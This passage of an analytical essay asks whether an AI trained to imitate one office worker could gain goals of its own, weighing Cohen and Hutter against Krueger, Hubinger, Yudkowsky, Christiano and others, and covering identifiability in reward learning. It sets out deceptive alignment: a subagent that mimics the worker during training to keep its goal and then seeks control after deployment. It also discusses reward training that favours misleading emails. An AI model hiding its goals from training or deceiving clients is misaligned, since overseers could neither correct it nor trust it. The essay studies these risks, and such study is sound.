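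Some behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, then answered "No", then changed its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited skill, comparing it to an author who believes that water boils at 50°C and gives a character the same mistaken belief. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the persona selection model harder to test, because any email that Alice would never have written could count as a poor portrayal of her. It would be less plausible if the supposed errors kept favouring the same outcome.

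Marks and colleagues also have a general reason to expect most of a model's goal-directed behaviour to come from the characters it portrays. A pre-trained model can already portray many kinds of people pursuing goals, and post-training aims for conduct that a helpful person could plausibly show. Adapting this ability should be easier than developing a separate agent, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into wings, flippers and hands. However, networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate, so their skill in pursuing a goal did not come from portraying a character. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier post-training could produce more agency of this kind, though they saw no sign during 2025 that their theory was getting worse at predicting behaviour.

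This favours the operating-system picture somewhat more for a system like Alice's than for commercial assistants, provided the firm trained it only to predict. If the firm started from a finished commercial assistant, whatever that assistant's post-training added could carry over.

### Computing a plan and carrying it out

Predicting Alice may require working out her plans. If she intends to offer a discount on Monday, call on Wednesday and send a contract on Friday, a good prediction of Monday's email depends on the whole sequence. Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that this makes imitation dangerous. On this argument, an imitator that can simulate planning must contain a planning routine. The routine will probably find that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and so it will do that.

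Their reply depends on what a planning routine does. It takes in a goal, a set of available actions and an account of how those actions affect the world, and it returns a sequence of actions. In their example, the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and use a bank account, so the routine returns a list of keystrokes. The computers are manufactured only if something sends the emails and spends the money, and the argument gives no reason to think that any part of the imitator would do so.

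Cohen and Hutter allow for an exception. The one immediate effect of returning a plan is to put certain values into the computer's memory. If the available actions were writes to those memory locations, then finishing the calculation would carry out the plan. But the argument gives a reason to expect only a routine that imitates human planning, and people don't plan by choosing values for a computer's memory.

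This shows that a planning routine inside the predictor need not act on its own behalf. Alice's plan can still go ahead, because in the office a mail program does send the emails. Monday's discount reaches the client, and on Wednesday the predictor reads a thread that contains the discount and works out afresh what Alice would do next. The written record links the two days well enough for the client to receive the whole plan without the predictor storing any intention, provided that small errors do not build up.

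### A predictor with only one character

Most of the case for separating predictor and character relies on the predictor's ability to write different people. The model that wrote Linda and David is distinct from each of them partly because it could write the other. A perfect predictor of Alice alone lacks this ability. It produces other voices only when Alice would and as she would, for example when she drafts a letter in her director's name or invents an angry customer for a training exercise.

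In terms of porby's thermostat, a predictor of many people is like the device before anyone sets a temperature, and the name at the top of the thread is its dial. A predictor of Alice alone is more like a thermostat with no dial, fixed at 72 degrees. One could still say that the preference belongs to the manufacturer and that the parts inside only respond to heat, but the thermostat would keep the room at 72 even if someone in it wanted 65.

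The predictor only maps inputs to outputs, but porby concedes in the *FAQ* that one can describe Alice that way too, so this doesn't distinguish them. Anyone who holds that the preferences belong to Alice and not to the predictor therefore needs a difference between the two that would remain even if the predictor copied her perfectly. Two formal criteria of agency give different results.

### Scoring the behaviour

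*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much it helps.

The calculation starts with a set of decisions and a utility function U that the system might be pursuing. For every average level of utility that a policy could reach, one finds the most random policy that reaches it. Together these policies represent agents that pursue U with every degree of skill and are otherwise unpredictable. The score is then

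MEG = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(d | x) − log(1/k))],

where π′ ranges over those policies, d is the decision the system actually makes in context x, k is the number of options, and the sum runs over the decisions. The expectation E is an average over the system's actual behaviour. A score of zero means that assuming the goal predicts the behaviour no better than guessing at random.

In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Suppose half of Alice's clients will renew only if she offers a discount, the other half only if she offers a shorter contract, and she also picks the right offer 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy picks it 80% of the time too, so the average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two offers gives log 0.5 = −0.69. Alice's score for the goal of renewal is the difference, 0.19. If she always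 chose correctly, it would be 0.69.

The formula doesn't depend on what produced the behaviour. A perfect predictor of Alice, sending offers to the same clients, also scores 0.19. A predictor that picks the right offer only 70% of the time scores 0.08.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG score is zero for any goal that its decisions cannot affect. The predictor's score for renewal is zero while its offers go into a file that nobody reads. The score rises to 0.19 when the firm connects the mail account, although no weight in the network has changed. This fits Cohen and Hutter's distinction between computing a plan and carrying it out. MEG therefore measures the network together with its connections to the world, which is closer to the deployed system than to the predictor alone.

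The score also depends on which threads are included. Suppose a predictor covers Alice and Ben equally, and under Ben's name, 80% of the time, it makes the offer that loses the renewal. Over all the threads, the two tendencies cancel, and the score for renewal is zero. Over either person's threads alone, the score is 0.19, because the measure gives equal credit for reliably bringing about the opposite of a goal. Restricting the threads to Alice's selects her tendency, much as setting the thermostat's dial selects a temperature.

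### Changing what the actions do

MacDermott and colleagues contrast their score with an earlier criterion from Kenton and colleagues, which gives a yes-or-no answer. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. To apply the criterion, someone has to label by hand which variables are ordinary events and which are the mechanisms that govern them. In Alice's office, the link she puts in an email is an ordinary variable, and the rule that determines which form the link opens is a mechanism.

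Suppose link A opens a renewal form and link B opens a cancellation form. Then a technician swaps them. The table shows which link each of three senders would use before any client complains. The third sender is an imaginary agent that wants renewals as much as Alice does and knows it is the office's software.

| What happens | Alice at her desk | Perfect predictor of Alice | Agent that wants renewals and knows it is the software |
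|---|---|---|---|
| The links swap for everyone, and a notice arrives in the inbox | B | B | B |
| The links swap for everyone, and nobody is told | A | A | A |
| The links swap for everyone, and Alice hears of it by telephone | B | A | A |
| The links swap only in messages the software sends, and a notice in the inbox explains this | A | A | B |

When the notice is in its context, the predictor changes its policy because Alice would, so it passes the test. Without the notice, both the predictor and Alice carry on as before, and nobody would take that as a reason to deny that Alice is an agent. The telephone call leads Alice and the predictor to act differently only because it never entered the predictor's context.

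In the last row, by contrast, the predictor has all the relevant information and still sends clients to the cancellation form. Alice, typing her own messages, would rightly ignore a notice about the software, so an accurate predictor of Alice ignores it too. An agent that wanted renewals as she does and knew its own messages had the fault would switch to B.

The firm could close this gap by rewording the notice so that it seemed to be about Alice's own messages. Complaints from clients would also help, since Alice would look into them and the predictor would write as she would. Both corrections depend on what Alice would do if she read the same words.

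Retraining gives the same result. If the links had been the other way round for everyone from the start, Alice would have used B, and so would a predictor trained on her records. If the fault affected only the software's messages, Alice would still have used A, and so would a predictor retrained on her records. A system rewarded for each renewal would end up using B in both cases. The predictor's policy therefore depends on the effects of Alice's actions, and it depends on the effects of its own actions only to the extent that Alice would respond to them. This gives a testable meaning to the claim that the preferences are "really Alice's".

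### Which disagreements are about words

Suppose one observer says that the office system has Alice's preferences, and another says that it only portrays someone who has them. If the system predicts her perfectly and its situation matches one she could be in, both observers should expect the same emails and the same number of renewals. The system's MEG score would also be the same whichever observer is right, so in this case their disagreement is about words.

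The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the links are faulty. An observer who takes "has Alice's preferences" to mean that the system will do whatever secures renewals should expect link B in the last row, while an observer who thinks the system is predicting Alice should expect link A.

The coin-flip experiment suggests another test. The firm could fine-tune a general language model on Alice's emails, give it half of a message from a client, and ask it to predict whether the client will renew. If the wish for renewal belongs only to the simulated Alice, the forecast should be about as accurate as it was before fine-tuning. If the model itself has taken on the wish, the forecast will lean towards renewal, even though the client wrote the message.

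The most distinctive prediction comes from the shoggoth picture, which implies that the system will sometimes act differently from Alice and that these departures will tend to serve the same end. Ordinary prediction errors should have no common end. Knowing Alice better would not help anyone predict the departures, because the end would not be hers.

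## The view that imitation can produce goals of its own

A system trained to imitate Alice learns from records of only her own actions, so if its departures from her all served one goal, the source of that goal would need explaining. Several writers have described ways that such training could produce a goal Alice lacks. They made their arguments in blog posts, a tweet, a short story and a research paper about a different kind of training, and most claimed only that this is possible. Cohen and Hutter reply to them as arguments that an advanced imitator would probably cause human extinction. That conclusion is much stronger than the claim that Alice's system might have some goal she lacks, so a good reply to it might not refute the weaker claim.

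### A planner without its limits

David Krueger points out in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that people's decisions come partly from planning. A flexible learner that favours simple explanations, trained on those decisions, should therefore learn something close to the planning process behind them, though it probably won't get every detail right. If it misses a limit on the planning, it could become a planner with goals the person never had and take steps the person would never take. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a certain number of steps ahead, and the learner copies the planning without that cut-off.

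Suppose Alice values each option by adding up the profit it will bring in over the next 10 steps, where a step might be a working day, and ignores anything later. The copy adds up all the profit, however late it comes. On tasks that pay off completely within 10 steps, the two totals are equal, so the copy always chooses as she does. If a client then offers either 1 unit of profit now or 5 units at step 20, Alice takes the 1 unit because she counts the later profit as 0, while the copy waits for the 5 units.

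No one could have found the difference from records of the shorter tasks. The copy's rule is also shorter than Alice's because it doesn't specify a cut-off. Krueger has since said that this is the main worry. Planning without human limits is presumably simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner that favours simplicity might arrive at it first.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a simpler rule keeps its advantage only until the data outweigh it. Invented numbers show how quickly that can happen. Suppose that leaving out the cut-off shortens the description by 7 bits (binary digits), and that the learner halves its initial confidence in a rule for every extra bit. It then starts out favouring the unlimited planner by 2^7, or 128 to 1. Next it sees a record in which Alice took 1 now over 5 at step 20. To allow for slips, let each rule give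 a probability of 0.98 to the choice it predicts. The record is then 49 times as likely if Alice has a cut-off (0.98/0.02), so the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1. A second such record makes the odds about 19 to 1 in favour of the cut-off.

Alice's records in the example contain no such choices, but the example assumes that a task rewarded within 10 steps has no consequences afterwards, which is rarely true of real tasks. A planner with no limit could use almost any spare afternoon to gain money or influence that would be useful decades later, whereas Alice stops work at six and goes home. Cohen and Hutter observe that even people's most painstaking work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from the behaviour of something that would first take over the world to make sure it succeeded. On this view, nearly every record of human behaviour is evidence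 that the person does not plan without limit.

They also consider a learner that treats most of Alice's choices as human but attributes a few, which she happened to make perfectly, to an optimal planner. This learner would need a general rule plus a separate goal for each exception, which they call "curiously cumbersome". It would also be hard to collect records of only perfect choices, since people generally cannot recognise them.

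These replies don't rule out smaller errors. If the latest payoff Alice waited for came at step 10, and the earliest she turned down was at step 20, any cut-off from 10 to 19 fits her records. A copy with a cut-off of 17 would sometimes wait when she would not. Krueger notes that missing information can also distort the copy. If Alice refused a delayed payment because she had heard by phone that the client was nearly bankrupt, a learner that had no record of the call might attribute her refusal to impatience. Krueger allows that such mistakes may be fairly harmless, since the copy still plans in roughly human ways for roughly human ends.

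The calculation above treats the learner as comparing every possible rule at once, but Krueger suspects that neural networks learn more by suddenly discovering general rules and then adding exceptions in later training. The concern is that a network might discover planning first and the human restrictions on it later. Cohen and Hutter answer that if a better explanation is only a small edit away, an advanced learner will probably make the edit. That may be true of the finished network but not of a half-trained one. The half-trained planner would do harm only if someone deployed it too early, or if it could somehow prevent the rest of training from correcting it.

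### An objective that only correlates with Alice's behaviour

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raises a similar worry with the example of a trustworthy person called Bob. If developers train a model on Bob's behaviour and know only that it behaves like him, Hubinger thinks they have probably produced a subagent whose objective merely happens to correlate with what Bob does. He would not consider such a model safe to scale up, and perhaps not even safe to train.

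In Alice's office, the subagent's objective might be to get friendly replies from clients. Renewals, honest advice and friendly replies mostly go together in her records. But when the product is faulty, giving honest advice conflicts with getting a friendly reply. Alice warns the client anyway, and a subagent that wanted a friendly reply would not. If her records include such warnings, the subagent will predict them badly and training will change it. If they don't, the loss will be the same whether the subagent has its own objective or hers.

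Hubinger would instead prefer a model that really aims to imitate Bob, with an objective of the form U(x, y) that concerns only its own outputs. By contrast, an agent that wanted the world to contain accurate imitations of Bob would have a reason to acquire more computers to produce them.

### A subagent that imitates Alice on purpose

A subagent could also get past records that set its objective apart from Alice's, provided it understood its situation. It would write whatever Alice would write for as long as training lasted. Hubinger and several co-authors described this possibility, which they call deceptive alignment, in a 2019 paper on reinforcement learning. Carried over to imitation, the argument runs as follows:

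- Training on Alice's records could produce a network that simulates her and outputs what the simulation does. It could also produce a network whose output a subagent controls.
- The subagent believes that it is part of a program running on a computer on Earth, that training will alter its weights if its outputs differ from Alice's, and that its outputs after deployment will affect the world.
- It therefore imitates Alice during training, to keep its weights and its goal as they are.
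- After deployment it pursues the goal, by taking control over humanity if that would help.
- The two networks fit the records equally well, so a low loss does not show which of them training has produced.

Hubinger thinks the 2019 paper's reasoning applies to every kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter object that all the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, and that it claims only that deceptive alignment might happen.

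Cohen and Hutter then question whether the subagent would have the beliefs the argument gives it. A subagent can arise in an imitator only by helping it predict. As far as the subagent can observe, its actions only change which computations the network runs, and its work ends once the network has made its prediction. It may need a detailed picture of clients, contracts and Alice, but it never sees the network change any of them. So it doesn't need to picture a world that continues after the next adjustment to the weights, let alone one in which it will be deployed. They add that the subagent could not work out from physics, however much it knew, which part of the world counts as "itself". Existing planning programs work without any belief about which part of the world they are.

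This reply is more convincing for a network trained from scratch on Alice's records than for a general language model fine-tuned on them, because the general model has already been trained on a lot of text about how developers train and deploy language models. Giving a model a view of what it is doesn't seem hard either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* did so by fine-tuning, though it found a preference in the models' answers and no hidden subagent. Cohen and Hutter can still say that imitation gives a subagent no use for facts about deployment, even when the network contains those facts.

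Their other reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. To imitate Alice, a deceptive network needs a part that works out what she would do, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator. During training, the subagent only passes on the subimitator's answer. They argue that a fixed connection could do this equally well and would free the subagent's weights for something useful, such as spotting exceptions in Alice's behaviour.

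The subagent could not easily protect itself from training by choosing its outputs. After each example, training calculates a separate adjustment for every weight, and a large network has billions of weights. The subagent can in effect only endorse the subimitator's answer or not. If it doesn't, the output stops resembling Alice's and training alters the subagent. If it does, the adjustments are still very unlikely to be zero, and the subagent has no other way to influence them.

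Cohen and Hutter consider the possibility that the subagent and the subimitator share the same weights. They imagine a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist behind a piece of audio. If training continues with pictures alone, the network slowly loses its ability to name artists because its weights adapt to pictures. Cohen and Hutter expect a subagent's unused abilities to fade in the same way, but they admit that the argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

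This argument has a gap, because gradient descent changes a weight only to the extent that doing so would change the loss. Weights that store the subagent's plans for deployment may not affect any prediction during training, in which case gradient descent would leave them alone. They could still decay, since many training procedures shrink every weight slightly at each update. If the shrinkage is one part in 10,000, a weight with no effect on the loss falls to 0.7% of its original size after 50,000 updates. If it is one part in a million, the weight keeps 95% of its size. The plans could therefore erode quickly or slowly, and Cohen and Hutter do not estimate the speed.

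porby's *FAQ* approaches the problem from the other end, by considering how such a subagent could develop at all. porby accepts that some setting of the weights would produce a subagent that handles most of the predictions while concealing a goal. Gradient descent reaches new settings by small steps, however, and a subagent would probably have a goal before it was capable enough to hide it. During all that time, training would be working against the goal. A sudden jump to a fully formed deceiver is also unlikely, unless it lies very close to the ordinary predictor.

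The size of the push depends on how often the goal interferes with prediction. Suppose it interferes in 1% of threads, and in those threads the system gives Alice's actual reply a probability of 0.01 where a faithful predictor would give 0.7. The loss on each such thread rises by log(0.7/0.01) = 4.25, so the average over all threads rises by about 0.04. In the earlier example about moving a deadline, the lowest possible average was 0.80, so this is an increase of about 5%, which is easily detectable in training. If the goal interfered in one thread in a million, the average would rise by about 0.000004, and training might never remove the goal.

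porby's argument is therefore strong against a clumsy subagent and weaker against one whose goal almost never affects a training example. porby would be "pretty surprised" if a predictor failed in this way, but would like to see researchers try to produce the failure in small models, and is unsure how they could do so without contriving it.

### A subagent that decides what to think about

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) gives a different reason to expect a subagent. Some people had proposed building a superintelligence that would only answer questions and would therefore need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that such a system "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what information to acquire, how to search for an answer and, on his assumptions, how to improve its own program. Even answering "7:30" when asked the time depends on a watch, the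 money that bought it and the learned skill of turning one's head to look, though the person answering may not feel that any goal was involved.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator can develop a goal of its own. A system trained to predict Alice might do better to review the contract than her calendar before predicting how she will answer a complaint. Some part of the network has to direct its attention, and that part has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so they conclude that this part will recognise this and seek control.

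Cohen and Hutter point out that this goal is very short-term, and control over humanity is useful mainly for long-term goals. Their main reply concerns how the subagent would model the consequences of its choices. In one possible model, which covers only the computation, looking at the contract leads to a better prediction, looking at the calendar leads to a worse one, and nothing after the prediction matters. Another model adds that the computation takes place in a machine on Earth, through which the subagent's choices could affect the world. Both models account for everything the subagent has observed, but the first is simpler, so the subagent has no reason to adopt the second.

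A critic might answer that the larger model requires nothing extra, because the subagent needs a good understanding of the world to predict Alice well, and the world includes the computer the subagent runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that knowing what happens in the world is different from knowing what would happen if one chose differently. A complete history of the office would include the moment when the system looked at the contract, but not what would have followed if it had looked at the calendar. To compare the two, the subagent needs a rule that connects each choice to a change in a particular computer, and no description of how the world works supplies that rule by itself.

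Computers affect their surroundings while they calculate. *Dreams of Friendliness* gives the example of a spinning hard drive, whose gravity shifts nearby objects by minute distances. Cohen and Hutter need only assume that the subagent has never observed such effects, which is likely because engineers design hardware to behave the same whatever it is calculating. A subagent that has never observed an outside effect has no reason to look for a way to produce one.

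Simplicity favours opposite kinds of explanation in the arguments about planning and attention. In Krueger's case it favours the dangerous explanation, and Alice's records have to outweigh it, whereas here it favours the harmless one and nothing in ordinary training counts against that. This could change if the firm kept retraining the system on threads that its own emails had influenced, because a model confined to the computation would then leave out effects that show up in later data.

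Yudkowsky's original argument also relied on a system that rewrites its own code until it becomes superintelligent, which behavioural cloning does not involve. The part of the argument that applies to Alice's system is the claim that good prediction can require choices about what to compute. That claim is plausible. If it is true, the system would have a goal that is not Alice's, namely predicting well, but that goal would end with each prediction.

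### The ability to reason from ends to means

In January 2023 Yudkowsky made a shorter argument on Twitter, this time about imitators of people. He wrote that if you can simulate a human doing mathematics or finding means to an end, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Cohen and Hutter's reply to this argument about planning routines is that a system can work out a plan without carrying it out.

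They also object to the phrase "means-end reasoning", which can refer to two very different activities. Cohen and Hutter describe the way people reason from ends to means as fairly good and a bit lazy, whereas an ideal reasoner would use every resource it could ever reach. Predicting Alice requires simulating her kind of reasoning, and anyone who thinks it requires the ideal kind needs to explain how that would help predict her emails. When Alice wants a renewal, she considers a discount, a call and perhaps lunch, so a routine that included options such as taking over the client's company would make worse predictions.

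Neither reply refutes Yudkowsky's sentence taken by itself, because in it he claims only that the ability exists. A good predictor of Alice can plan about as well as she can. While predicting her, it plans with the goals it attributes to her or to the people she is thinking about. Someone could still use the ability for something else, by prompting the system with a different goal or training it further.

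### Stories and simulated worlds

In a 2022 short story, Gwern Branwen suggests that an imitator could pick up a goal from fiction. As Cohen and Hutter restate the idea, an imitator of human writing comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as such stories usually go, by taking over the world. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

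Cohen and Hutter think the imitator would have little reason to make the mistake, because people on Earth produced its training data. That remains the better explanation of the data unless someone deliberately prompts the imitator with such a story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can write that the AI seizes control of every government but cannot write a plan that would work, because no human knows one. Connecting the author's document to the internet as the story went along would not endanger the real world.

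This works well against stories of world conquest but less well against ordinary crime, as in the earlier example in which familiar plots made Alice embezzle. Human authors know how people embezzle, and some of their methods would work. So a plot could lead the office system to pursue a goal that Alice never had, without a subagent or any knowledge beyond what people have written down.

porby's doubts about hidden subagents assume that there is little room for one between a network's input and its output. In an extreme counterexample, porby imagines a predictor that contains a whole world of sentient beings, one of whom guesses something about the nature of that reality. A deceptive subagent seems much more likely to develop there.

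Paul Christiano offers an argument, which he considers only possibly correct, that involves beings of this sort inside an idealised predictor. The predictor treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. (*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains this weighting, named after Ray Solomonoff, and restates the argument.) Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Such beings might guess that someone is using programs like theirs to make predictions, and broadcast sequences that match the data of worlds worth influencing. If a match is good enough, the predictor comes to rely on it, and the beings can insert a well-timed error that serves their ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings must pick our world, and a place in it, from some range of important and exploitable worlds. A program that picks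 from the same range directly, without simulating any beings, would produce the same data and be shorter, so the predictor should give it more weight. The dispute is unresolved. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how a former sceptic came to accept it in part, while a participant in the discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that the beings would need a more efficient method of prediction than the predictor that contains them. These arguments are hard to apply to Alice's system, which does not search through all possible programs.

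### What the replies assume

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about highly capable learners, because it repeatedly assumes that the learner will replace an explanation that fits badly with a better one. A very weak learner may fail to do this, but it would also be bad at planning. The doubtful cases are networks in between, which plan well enough to get things done but have not learned some of the limits on how Alice plans. Krueger's half-trained network is one example, and a finished network could be another if the firm stopped training early to save money.

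Their argument is also about pure imitation. They regard agents that plan over the long term, including many reinforcement learners, as a serious danger, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Suppose the firm kept training its finished predictor of Alice, now with a reward for every renewal. An email that concealed a defect might earn the reward where an honest one did not. Training would then make the predictor more likely to write misleading emails, and writing something Alice never would have written would no longer count as an error.

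A firm could move away from pure imitation without quite meaning to. Alice learns on the job, and after six months with a new product she gives advice that she could not have given at its launch. A predictor with fixed weights can learn only from what fits in its context, so the firm will eventually want to update it. Training it on Alice's new emails would still be imitation, but she may no longer be writing any. If the firm instead trains it on which of the predictor's emails brought in renewals, that is reinforcement learning.

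Finally, several of the replies depend on records to rule out rival explanations, and records can do so only for choices like those they contain. Records of Alice's ordinary working days may be enough to rule out a planner that would take over the world, but not one that is merely more patient than she is. If nobody offered Alice a choice between 1 now and 5 at step 20 while the software was recording, a predictor with her cut-off and one with a longer cut-off can have exactly the same loss, and the firm may find out which it has only when a client makes the offer.

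## What observed behaviour reveals about a person's preferences

porby's perfect predictor of one person has data for every situation, while Alice's firm has a few years of office records. How far her system can share her preferences depends first on how much those records contain. Economists and AI researchers study this as a problem of identifiability. A utility function is identifiable if only that function fits the available observations, and unidentifiable if several different ones fit equally well.

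### One missing comparison

Suppose that when a client complains, Alice can either telephone (a) or write an apology (b), and that she telephones 90% of the time. The logistic choice model turns such frequencies into utilities. It assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and that slips become rarer as the difference in utility grows:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

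Dividing the probability of a by the probability of b gives e^(u(a) − u(b)). Here the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so u(a) − u(b) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Only differences matter in this model, so we can set u(b) to 0 and u(a) to about 2.2.

Suppose the firm now lets its staff offer refunds (c), which it never did while the software was recording. One predictor might behave as if u(c) were 5 and choose a refund over a call 94% of the time. Another might behave as if u(c) were −3 and choose it less than 1% of the time. Both give the call a probability of 0.9 in every recorded complaint, so both have an average loss of 0.33, which is the lowest possible. They disagree about whether a refund is better than a call, and nothing Alice did is evidence for one over the other. Which predictor the firm gets depends on the learning method and any other data used to train the network.

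If one more comparison shows that Alice chooses calls and refunds equally often, u(c) must also be 2.2. The model then predicts that she would choose a refund over a written apology 90% of the time, although nobody has seen her make that choice. Each comparison measures a frequency, so it requires many choices. If she split ten choices evenly, the difference between u(a) and u(c) could still plausibly be anything from −1.2 to 1.2. If she split a thousand evenly, the range would be about −0.12 to 0.12.

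The model reduces the data needed by more as the number of options grows. With 100 options, 99 well-chosen comparisons are enough to calculate every utility, and so to predict Alice's choices for all 4,950 possible pairs. A predictor that treated each pair as a separate fact would need records of every pair. The reduction comes entirely from assuming that Alice has a utility function and that her slips follow the formula.

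Alice's slips also show how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she always telephoned, the records would show that she prefers calls but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons can for this reason reveal more than perfectly consistent ones, but stresses that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The figure of 2.2 also assumes a certain level of noise. If Alice were half as sensitive to differences in utility as the formula assumes, the same 90% would imply a difference of 4.4.

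### Choices that lead to further choices

Alice makes many of her choices for their consequences. Researchers model this with a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to moving from state s to state s′ by taking action a. The agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, for a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

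Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that it is impossible to infer a person's preferences exactly from their behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour in any one environment. One of them gives the same reward to everything, so whatever Alice does counts as optimal. If we assume only that she acts optimally, no number of records can rule this function out. The logistic model does rule it out, because under that model an indifferent person would telephone about half the time.

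Ng and colleagues had described a subtler ambiguity in 1999, which researchers call potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (and zero to states where the process ends), and define a new reward function

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent that maximises R′ behaves exactly like one that maximises R. For example, suppose Alice receives an enquiry and can ignore it or send a draft contract. Once she has sent a draft, she can drop it or pursue it until the client signs. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 in the state where the client has a draft and 0 in every other state.

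| Reward function | Sending a draft | Getting it signed | Dropping it | Ignoring the enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: only signed contracts are worth having | −1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| R′: sending drafts is also rewarding | 3.5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Sending a draft and getting it signed is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under R and 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8 under R′. With a draft outstanding, getting it signed is better than dropping it by 10 points under both. The amount Φ adds when the agent enters a state is subtracted when the agent leaves it, so over a whole sequence of actions only the starting value Φ(s) remains, and that is the same whatever the agent does.

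This ambiguity is harmless for prediction because, as Skalse and colleagues note, shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. A closely related ambiguity can make predictions wrong. The formula adds a bonus for sending a draft only if the draft reaches the client. Every draft in Alice's records did reach the client, so the records fit equally well if sending a draft is worth 3.5 to her wherever it goes. Suppose a faulty mail filter now diverts every draft to an archive that nobody reads, and Alice knows it. If she values only signed contracts, sending a draft is worth −1 and she stops. If she values the act itself, it is still worth 3.5 and she continues.

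Skalse and colleagues prove that many types of data can leave a learned reward function essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in a new environment. These types include everything that can be calculated from the long-run values an agent places on its actions. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. Skalse and colleagues add that when the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

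### What more environments add

The faulty mail filter also shows how to resolve the ambiguity. Anyone who watched Alice stop sending drafts would know that she did not value sending them for its own sake.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much a second environment can reveal. They assume that the demonstrator follows a version of the logistic rule that takes future rewards into account. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and let λ measure how random the choices are. Then for any function v whatever on the states, the reward function

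f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a leads to)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. If there are 100 states with five actions in each, the reward function consists of 500 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so complete knowledge of the policy supplies only 400 independent facts. The remaining 100 numbers are the values of v, which measure how good each state is in the long run. Behaviour in one environment reveals only the combined value of an action's immediate reward and its consequences.

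With a second environment, the policies give 500 equations for 200 unknowns, since each environment has its own 100 long-run values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments are different enough, the policies determine the reward except for a constant added to everything. Observing behaviour under the same rewards but a different discount rate can also be enough.

To recover the reward function this way, the observer has to know the policy in every state, the effects of every action, the discount rate and the level of randomness. The reward function must also be the same in both environments. The reward for a state that the demonstrator can never reach remains undetermined, because the observer never sees how they would act there. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in measuring the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

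Amin and Singh instead assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally and that the experimenter chooses the environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It would do this if only x were rewarding, or if square y, on one of the shortest paths, were also mildly rewarding. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by moving the walls. When x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

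An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state needs very few experiments. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. Then, for each remaining state, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. This is close to how von Neumann and Morgenstern assign utilities. One experiment can test many states at once, so estimating the rewards of 1,000 states to a precision of 0.01 would take about 27 experiments. Even with unlimited experiments, the zero point and unit of the rewards stay arbitrary, as they are for utilities, and a reward function that gives every state the same reward still fits the agent's behaviour.

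Amin and Singh consider such complete control of an agent's environment unrealistic. They also tested a version in which the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 points, on average, for the square whose reward it misjudged most.

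Alice's firm cannot rearrange her life, but events do so to some extent when products fail, managers leave or clients go bankrupt. A single reorganisation of the office might reveal more about what she wants than ten years of one routine. Records of Ben's behaviour can't substitute for such changes, because two people's behaviour can be combined to infer preferences only if they want the same things. Unlike Alice, Ben wants the client to leave.

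### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume a known rule that connects what people want with what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be learned without one. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and limitations, and turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They then assume that an observer knows how the person would act in every possible situation, which is the full policy, and ask which pairs could have produced it.

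They show that any reward function can be part of such a pair. The proof is a single line, since for any R there is a planner that ignores R and simply produces π. Alice's habit of putting off invoices illustrates some of the rival pairs:

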